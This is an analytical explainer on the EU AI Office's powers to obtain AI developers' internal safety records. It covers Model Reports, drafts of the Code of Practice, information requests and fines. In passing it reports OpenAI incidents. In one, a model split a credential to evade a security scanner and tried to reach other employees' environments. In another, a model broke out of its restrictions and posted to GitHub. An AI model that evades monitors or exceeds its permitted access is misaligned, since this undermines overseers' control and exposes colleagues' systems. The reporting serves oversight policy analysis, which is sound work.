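# Sharing AI Developers' Internal Decision-Making Information with the EU AI Office: Powers, Confidentiality and Limits

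## What the AI Office is and what counts as internal decision-making information

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that develop these models, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Developers already write reports for the AI Office. They also produce test results, memos, forecasts and minutes for their own use, which their staff rely on to decide whether to continue training a model, let employees work with it or release it to the public. People disagree about how much of this internal material the AI Office should get.

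### The law and the bodies that apply it

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other businesses can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider" under the Act. Providers generally have to keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

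The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers to health, safety, security or society that the most capable models bring. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models in existence. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European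 Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Commission enforces these duties. The AI Office handles daily supervision, while the Commission takes formal decisions and imposes fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this central enforcement with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities enforce the same rules with uneven resources and results. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises and coordinates but has no power of its own to demand a provider's documents. A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office of a systemic risk through a "qualified alert", and the AI Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

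Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Anyone proposing to send the AI Office more documents has to consider how much a team of 36 can read.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Models already on the market before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. For the first year, the AI Office could ask developers for information but not compel them to provide it. It received information and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first tool. It gained the power to compel disclosure on 2 August 2026 and sent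 its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WSGR adds that the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not affect the August 2026 start of enforcement.

### How OpenAI decides whether a model moves on

OpenAI has described its procedure in enough detail to show what records it produces. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives the details. During research, the model trains and works in an environment cut off from the internet. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source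 code. In external deployment, OpenAI releases it to outside individuals and organisations. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may examine the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

These reviews generate a lot of material. 日本時事新聞 reports that before employees get a model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays logs from its programming assistant Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Once employees are using the model, OpenAI monitors all of its output. Before public release, staff review the warnings that the monitoring raised.

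OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rulebook for the gravest risks, describes the formal paperwork. Staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report covering the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company commits to documenting the reports submitted to the group and the group's decision and reasoning, so a written record should exist for every model that goes through the process.

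OpenAI also wants a more demanding kind of document. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, contains early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so a regulator that asked for one now might get an incomplete one.

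### The kinds of internal information

The internal decision record is all the material a developer's staff use to make a decision about a model. Its parts differ greatly in what a regulator could learn from them and in what they would reveal to a competitor who obtained them.

| Kind | What a regulator could learn | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results: scores, transcripts, monitoring logs | Whether the developer's summary fits the data, and how hard the testers tried | The model's strengths and failures, the test methods, sometimes a usable technique |
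| Interpretive memos | Why staff read an unclear result as safe or dangerous | How cautious the developer is, and where it draws its lines |
| Forecasts of coming capabilities | What to prepare for, and whether the developer foresaw a danger | Research direction and expected pace |
| Safety-case documents | The full argument from evidence to conclusion, with its assumptions | The design of the safeguards, including gaps an attacker could use |
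| Minutes of release decisions | Who decided, on what evidence and over what objections | How the developer trades speed against risk |
| Legal advice | How the company reads its duties and where it sees exposure | Weak points in a lawsuit; little of technical value |
| Product timetables | Whether the launch date left time for testing | When to expect a launch, and how to time its own |
| Informal messages | Doubts and pressure that never reached a formal document | Fragments of all the above, and who the key staff are |

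The table's descriptions of technical and formal material are based on OpenAI's publications. For legal advice, timetables and messages, the table relies on what such documents usually contain in any large company.

How a developer interprets a test result can decide whether training continues. In August 2026 OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on the results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is critical in this area if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra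 was a judgement that the test scores do not contain. The AI Office could not tell from the scores alone why OpenAI drew the line where it did, and it could not check the reasoning if it had only the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode from the same summer and shows what a published summary leaves out. The company had given some employees limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, and the model split the credential into two disguised pieces to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and staff judged every action the safeguards missed to be of low severity.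 The post gives no counts or rates. In one of the low-severity cases, a model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. Someone outside the company might grade that case differently, but would need the transcripts to do so.

The same post contains the best available evidence of what a rival could gain. During an internal test on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. It was supposed to report this only on Slack, but it broke out of its restrictions and posted the method publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. The contest is open and its participants build on one another's work, so a commercial rival would probably profit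 more slowly from a leaked document. Still, the leak was a single output from a single evaluation, and files of raw test results contain outputs of this kind.

Developers' safety papers often contain commercial information, so it is hard to hand over one without the other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its risk procedures under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, covers the Model Report, a document that signatories of the Code prepare for the AI Office on each model. Every six months OpenAI considers whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if, among other grounds, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Nobody can check the use of that exception without the release timetable. Under OpenAI's 2025 rulebook, the Safety Advisory Group is also to weigh the risk that other companies'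 models already pose, and OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Minutes of such a decision would contain both safety reasoning and an assessment of competitors.

Forecasts and legal advice also shape decisions well before release. OpenAI uses forecasts to choose when during development to test a model that might already pose a severe risk. Its legal department determines which changes the *Frontier Governance Framework* needs, so lawyers' advice will contain some of the reasons for the text that regulators read.

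### The question in dispute

A Model Report can differ from an internal decision record without anyone having misled anyone. The report is shorter, and its author writes it with legal duties and an outside reader in mind. The two OpenAI documents also define the danger differently. The company's own rulebook defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its framework for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and here the regulatory threshold is lower. A Model Report can therefore be accurate by its own definitions and still not answer the question that the Safety Advisory Group was debating.

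One proposed remedy is equal information, under which the regulator would receive the same information as the developer's own decision-makers. This standard is imprecise because insiders do not all see the same things. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gets the test reports, the leadership gets the group's recommendation, and other employees can request a summary. The chair of the board committee, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had at many other times sought information or further data before its final review, according to testimony quoted by the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). Under EU law, the provider is a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board is responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes.

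The dispute is over how much of a developer's internal record the AI Office should be able to see, beyond the report written for it. Access equal to the leadership's would cover the file given to the people who approved the model, while access equal to the researchers' would cover the logs and transcripts used to prepare that file, and perhaps the messages in which staff argued about it.

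## What developers hand over without being asked

The AI Office routinely learns about a developer's reasoning from documents that the developer writes for it, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 determines what they contain. Independent experts wrote the Code with input from around 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. A third chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains nearly everything relevant to internal decisions. This chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for the companies behind these models. Under three of them, companies send the AI Office documents without being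 asked: the Framework, the Model Report and reports of serious incidents. Keeping the commitments helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof.

### The Framework

A Framework describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. It centres on risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave an example for cyber offence, in which a model reaches an unacceptable tier if it can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. The company justifies its tiers in the Framework and outlines the safeguards each would need. It also names who is responsible for the risk and sets the points in development when it will run quick checks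 on a model.

The Framework must also contain forecasts. For each risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can also draw on surveys and forecasts that it produced jointly with other developers. The AI Office therefore learns when the company expects to exceed its current highest tier, but it may not learn the research team's own planning forecast or how much colleagues disagreed about it.

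The company must also describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to keep developing, release or use a model, and by what process. No company has to seek such input, but if a government agency had a way to delay a release, the Framework would have to describe it.

Under Measures 1.1 and 1.4, a company confirms its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office then gets unredacted access within five business days, so it should have the Framework at least about a week before release. "Confirmed" means that the company has approved the document through its own procedure, so the company keeps earlier drafts and the comments on them.

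The company must also assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The assessment must list every instance in which the company did not follow its own rules, with the reasons. Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, which come with a log of what changed and why. The company can therefore keep the assessment until the AI Office requests it, even though a regulator would want to read that list.

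### The Model Report

The Framework covers the company's general approach, and the Model Report covers what happened with one model. A company can combine several models in one report if their risk assessments make sense only together. Small companies may give less detail.

Under Measure 7.1, the company gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities and tendencies. It explains how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. It also supplies the principles it wants the model to follow and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

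Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", comes closest to the internal decision record. The company first gives a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. These margins allow for the possibility that the tests understated what the model can do, that its abilities may improve after the assessment, or that someone may get around the safeguards. The company then lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification relies on the model having no access to certain tools, the company should say that giving the model those tools would invalidate it. The company has to update the report when one of these conditions occurs, and the AI Office can also watch for them itself.

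The last part describes how the company decided to proceed. It must cover whether outside actors informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did. Beyond that, Samwald and colleagues set no minimum content. Suppose a company's safety group disagrees about an ambiguous cyber test. Two members want another month of testing, a narrow majority recommends release, and the chief executive agrees. The company could write that its safety group reviewed the evidence and recommended release, and that its leadership approved. That account would be true, and Measure 7.2 does not expressly require the vote, the objections or the names. The test's ambiguity should still appear somewhere, because the safety margin has to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability.

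Under Measure 7.3, which covers the evidence, the company reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It compares the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers push the model to its full ability. It describes its safeguards and their limitations, and the access and resources that its internal and external testers had. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

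The company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one such run. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 samples. Two other rules partly make up for the small sample. The company must add any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and it must supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office later asks. But the company's staff choose which transcripts are material, and the AI Office has to suspect a problem before it knows to ask for more samples.

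Under Measure 7.4, the company includes available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements permit. If no independent evaluator took part, it explains why. Under Measure 7.5, it reports anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes computation much more efficient, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

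### When the report is due and what a company may black out

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, and the AI Office has no review period before release. The company can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to contain only the company's reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, so the AI Office may get the test results behind those reasons as much as three weeks after release.

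After release, the company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. These grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's abilities. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change goes live. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed since the last report, the company considers it "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, or a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI's published framework repeats the exception for a more capable model.

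The last exception requires comparing the new model with a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no other known difference may materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, even though the AI Office never received a Model Report on it. A company launching its strongest model yet could hardly use this exception, but a smaller or cheaper version might qualify. The company would still need to justify the comparison in a Model Report.

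Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws that bind them require redactions. They may not redact commercial secrets, and rely instead on the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act to protect what they submit. They publish only summaries, and only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, along with details that would weaken a safeguard. The ban on redaction applies only to text in the report, so it does not cover a disagreement that the company never included.

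### Reports of serious incidents

When something goes badly wrong, a company has between two and 15 days to send a first report. The period begins when it learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or their removal by the model itself;
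- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's involvement, and what the company is doing or recommends. It does not have to explain the underlying cause. The company provides the root-cause analysis, including the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, as it becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks. The analysis must be complete in the final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The AI Office could therefore wait months for the full explanation if the problem takes that long to fix.

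A near miss alone does not trigger an incident report, but a company reports patterns of near misses if it can reasonably connect them to a serious incident. If the OpenAI model's failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments counts as a near miss, OpenAI would have to consider what the attempt means for its Framework and for any Model Report on that model or a similar one. It would not have to report the attempt separately to the AI Office.

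A company may also redact more from incident reports than from Model Reports. It may remove whatever other EU law requires it to withhold, such as personal data. It keeps its documentation for at least five years.

### Records kept for a request

Other records stay with the company until the AI Office asks for them. Under Measure 10.1, a company keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The company must keep them for at least ten years after the model's release. The Model Report requires only a high-level description of the architecture, so the AI Office gets the detailed one only on request.

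The second list in Measure 10.1 comes closer to the internal decision record. Companies must "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation. They must also be able to justify their choice of a particular practice if they rely on it to meet the Code. The AI Office can ask for this information as evidence that a company is keeping its commitments. The company does not have to store it in one place and may compile it after the request arrives. The measure does not require minutes, so a company could meet it with a log of decisions and dates. Someone who wanted to know what information the decision-makers had would need the original files rather than an account compiled afterwards.

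The Transparency chapter works the same way but covers less of the decision. It applies to all general-purpose models except free and open-source ones without systemic risk. Companies fill in a Model Documentation Form, which according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training method, data sources, and computing and energy use. Businesses that build on the model can get their part of the documentation within 14 days of asking. The AI Office gets its parts only on request. In the third draft, the chairs of the chapter's working group explained that each request would state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the AI Office's task at the time. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*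 refers readers to Measure 10.1 for the extra documentation that the Act requires. The form contains facts about a finished product but has no section on why the company thought it safe enough to release.

### How the drafts moved away from the internal record

The first draft, published on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), came very close to equal information. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarised the draft's version of the Model Report, then called the Safety and Security Report, as a document that should form the basis of any decision to develop or deploy the model. Measure 13.8 separately required the report to match what the company used internally for that decision, so the regulator and the company's leadership would have read much the same document.

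The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), dated 19 December, removed Measure 13.8 five weeks after it was introduced. In a note, the drafters explained that some respondents had called the requirement onerous and said it would harm internal decision-making. As an example, the drafters wrote that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. That worry is plausible, but the drafters cited no case in which this had happened and did not say how many respondents shared the concern.

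That requirement was replaced by a duty to include the reasoning and information that the company used to justify its decision, and to show clearly how the evidence leads to the safety claims. The two duties are easy to confuse, but a report that has to match the internal file will contain the inconvenient parts of that file, while a justification can be written later by someone else and include only what supports the conclusion.

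The third draft, of 11 March 2025, again narrowed the reasoning that companies had to provide, confining it to whether the safeguards were adequate. The drafters made this change because respondents had pointed to the complexity of the factors behind a release decision. The second draft had encouraged companies to consider the benefits of deployment as well. From the third draft on, a company had to explain why the risk was acceptable, but not why it wanted to release the model at that time or what it would lose by delaying.

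The required level of detail also fell. The second draft required the report to be detailed enough for the AI Office to assess the company's methods, while the third required enough detail for it to understand how the company had carried out its measures. The final text has no such general standard among its measures, only a recital that detail should be proportionate to the risk. The second draft had also proposed numerical targets, such as comparing every identified risk with and without safeguards. The drafters dropped these targets, saying that companies could game several of them.

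The final text dropped two larger commitments that were in the European Commission's third draft. The first was to send the AI Office an unredacted assessment within four weeks of notifying it of a new model with systemic risk. The assessment would have contained all available forecasts, all available risk analysis and the plans for safeguards, with updates at milestones if significant risks arose during development. Its removal matters most for models that a company has not released. The second was to answer the AI Office's questions about how companies were implementing the Code, including in interviews, which would have given the Office a voluntary way to learn things that nobody had written down.

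Not every change favoured the companies. The final text introduced the description of how the company decided to proceed and the random samples, which the third draft had not listed among the contents of the Model Report. It also restored six-monthly updates for the most capable models, after the third draft had dropped fixed intervals. Companies had to keep incident records for 12 months under the second draft, 36 months under the third and five years under the final text. The third draft had required an unredacted Model Report without exceptions, and the final text added the exception for national security. Overall, the AI Office ended up with more test evidence and a more specific justification than the early drafts had provided for, but with less of the internal discussion.

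### What a complete report can leave out

Set against the contents of a typical internal decision record, the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues divides the material as follows.

| Internal material | What the AI Office gets unasked | What can stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | All relevant results, five random samples per relevant evaluation, any transcripts that are material to a risk | All other transcripts and monitoring logs |
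| Interpretive memos | The final justification and its safety margins | Earlier readings and disagreements among staff |
| Forecasts | An estimate for the next tier of each tiered risk, with assumptions | Competing estimates and commercial forecasts |
| Safety-case documents | The argument, the conditions under which it fails, and the limits of the safeguards | Drafts and reviewers' comments |
| Minutes of release decisions | A description of how the company decided | The minutes, votes and objections |
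| Legal advice | Nothing | All of it |
| Product timetables | High-level technical plans for six months | Launch dates and the reasons for them |
| Informal messages | Nothing | All of them, unless one contains information that the report must cover |

A company could dispute little in the middle column, but the right-hand column depends on how broadly the Commission reads the text. Measure 7.3 requires the results of the risk analysis together with "any information relevant to understanding them". A memo in which a senior tester argues that a result is unreliable seems to fit those words. The chapter's measures are also to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that broad reading, a report that left out a serious and well-founded internal objection would be incomplete. On a narrower reading, the company must report the substance of the uncertainty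 but can leave out who raised it and in what document. Measure 7.2 supports the narrower reading, since its drafters knew of the duty to match internal material and chose to require a description instead.

The AI Office cannot tell from a Model Report alone whether the company left something out, because a report that suppresses an objection looks the same as one written when nobody objected. To find out, the Office would have to compare the report with the company's file.

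### Who has signed and what the others can expect

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must provide Model Reports under the Code but show in its own way that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright.

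Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. But it has not promised to write a Model Report, and it can show that it complies by other appropriate methods.

In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign thus volunteer less information, but the AI Office has more reason to use its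 formal powers against them.

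## How the AI Office can demand documents, and its first demands

The AI Office can ask a developer for its internal file in conversation, and the Commission can demand it. Christoph describes the formal powers as graduated, starting with documents, then an evaluation of the model, then corrective measures, with fines to enforce all three, but the law lets the Commission skip most of these steps. The main exception is that the Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient.

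### Dialogue before a demand

The European Commission expects to continue its technical compliance dialogues with developers, perhaps intensify them, and use its formal powers where the dialogues fall short. The Act's enforcement articles do not mention these dialogues, so developers have no express duty to take part and no legal deadline for answering. Article 101, which lists the conduct that can bring a fine, refers to requests under Article 91. A company that gives little detail in an informal dialogue therefore probably loses only the Office's goodwill. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative".

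Unlike informal dialogue, structured dialogue has a basis in the Act. The AI Office may, but need not, start one before requesting information, requesting access to a model or taking corrective measures. The Act lists subjects only for the dialogue before a request for model access. Paragraph 7, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the Office gather more information on "the internal testing of the model", "internal safeguards for preventing ..." and "other internal procedures and measures" the provider has taken to reduce those risks.

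Paragraph 7 comes closer than any other part of the Office's powers to naming the internal decision record. An official could ask who sits on the company's safety group, which papers its members receive before a meeting and whether anyone records dissent. But paragraph 7 does not require the company to answer. It also covers only what the company does about systemic risk, so a company could decline to discuss why it chose a particular launch date.

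### What an information request can reach

A provider must answer an information request under Article 91, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two kinds of material the Commission may request. One is the documentation the provider has drawn up under Article 53, which contains the general duties, and Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic risk. The other is "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

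How much of the internal decision record the Commission can get depends on that second category. It isn't limited to particular types of document, so the Commission can demand a memo about an ambiguous cyber test, a log of the safety group's decisions or a thread of staff messages if it needs them to judge whether the company met its obligations. Since Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Commission seems clearly able to demand a memo that staff relied on in that assessment. It would need a release timetable to check whether an imminent release excused a company from updating its Model Report, but probably not for other purposes. It could hardly claim to need a marketing plan with no bearing on risk.

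The purpose of a request also limits what the Commission can demand. It can ask for a developer's capability forecasts to check whether the Framework reflects them. It would have more trouble justifying the same request if it only wanted to know where the technology was heading. EU courts have also set limits, beyond those in Article 91, on how broad a demand for documents may be.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can send one without suspecting a breach. Someone with legal authority to represent the company answers, or its lawyers do, and the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers send. The engineer who ran a test may therefore never speak to the Office, even when the Office asks about that test.

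The Act sets no minimum time for an answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the Commission's powers began, sets the procedural rules. The Commission must consider the interests of everyone concerned when it sets a deadline, and it may grant an extension if the company gives good reasons before the deadline passes. Companies send their documents digitally, and a file that will not open counts as not received. The regulation also covers information that a company shares in real time or near real time through a software interface, and the Commission defines the method and duration. A live feed of alerts from a company's monitoring system would fit that description, but the regulation creates no separate duty to provide one, so the Commission would still need a basis in the Act.

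What the Office learns depends heavily on how it words its request. If it asks a company to describe how it decided to release a model, a truthful two-page summary is a complete answer, even if it leaves out that the safety group was split. If the Office instead asks for the minutes of every meeting at which the safety group discussed the model, a missing page makes the answer incomplete, and the company risks a fine. To make the second request, the Office has to know that the group exists and keeps minutes. This is easy for OpenAI, whose published rulebook names both the group and the reports it reads. For a company that publishes less, the Office could use a structured dialogue to find out which records exist and then request them by name.

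### The scientific panel's route to a request

The scientific panel can also prompt a request, which must then be necessary and proportionate for one of the panel's tasks. That task need not be assessing whether a particular company is complying.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for the panel's requests for information. The rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, needs the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20 people if the panel has its maximum of 60. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information, and that the amount, detail and type of material do not exceed what the task requires. Once the AI Office considers the request complete, it has two weeks to assess it, taking trade secrets into account. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission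 to issue an Article 91 request. If it refuses, it gives the panel its reasons.

Most panel members never see the answer, because the Office gives access only to the rapporteur and the appointed contributors, normally two, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that they will use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk.

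The panel can issue a qualified alert, its formal warning about a systemic risk, by a simple majority. Within two weeks of a complete alert, the Office decides whether to use any of its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or to close the matter. The panel can therefore press for access to internal documents, but the Office decides at every stage whether to grant it.

### Measures and fines

If documents show that a company has a problem, the Commission can request measures to fix it under Article 93, where necessary and appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask the company to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to put safeguards in place against a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request safeguards only after an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

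The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55. If the documents show that a company assessed a risk badly, the Commission apparently cannot use this measure to order a better assessment. It would have to evaluate the model first and then request safeguards, restrict the model or fine the company for breaking Article 55.

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer to put safeguards in place. The European Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by changing its conduct without a finding that it broke the law. In urgent cases, the Commission's July 2026 regulation allows it to take interim measures even before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage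 and a breach appears likely at first sight.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for its models, fails to comply with an information request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a requested measure or denies access for an evaluation. Christoph's article gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures involving information or access, but the Act's consolidated text contains no lower maximum for model providers. Article 99(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, used those figures for misleading information given to national authorities, which may explain the mistake.

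With ceilings of 1% for withholding documents and 3% for the breach that the documents would prove, a company with a damaging file might prefer the smaller fine. A single 3% ceiling for both removes much of that incentive. For Alphabet, by Christoph's estimate, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The actual fine would still depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so the Commission might set it far lower for one late reply than for a dangerous model. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a company could be fined for overlooking a folder of test transcripts because nobody searched for it properly.

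Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, but an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission seems unable to force a quick answer through periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions these payments but authorises only fines and sets no daily rate.

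### No inspections or interviews at model developers

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power to enter a model developer's offices, search its files on site or summon its employees for interviews. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the Act, gave the AI Office such powers only over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that run on a model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* says the Office has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or one in the same group, develops both. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms.

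The new powers are in Article 75a, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu. They compare with the powers over models as follows.

| Power | Over providers of models (Articles 91 to 93) | Over AI systems that the Office supervises (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | One kind of request, which the provider must answer | A "simple request" that the company may ignore, or a binding decision |
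| Entering offices | No | Yes, business premises in the EU |
| Examining and copying files on site | No | Yes |
| Questioning staff | No | Yes, during an inspection, with a record of the answers |
| Sealing rooms and records | No | Yes, for as long as the inspection requires |
| Ordering a company to keep documents | No | Yes |

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* says the voluntary simple request and the inspection powers came from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. It compares the inspection powers to those in competition law. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help carry it out, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether it is necessary.

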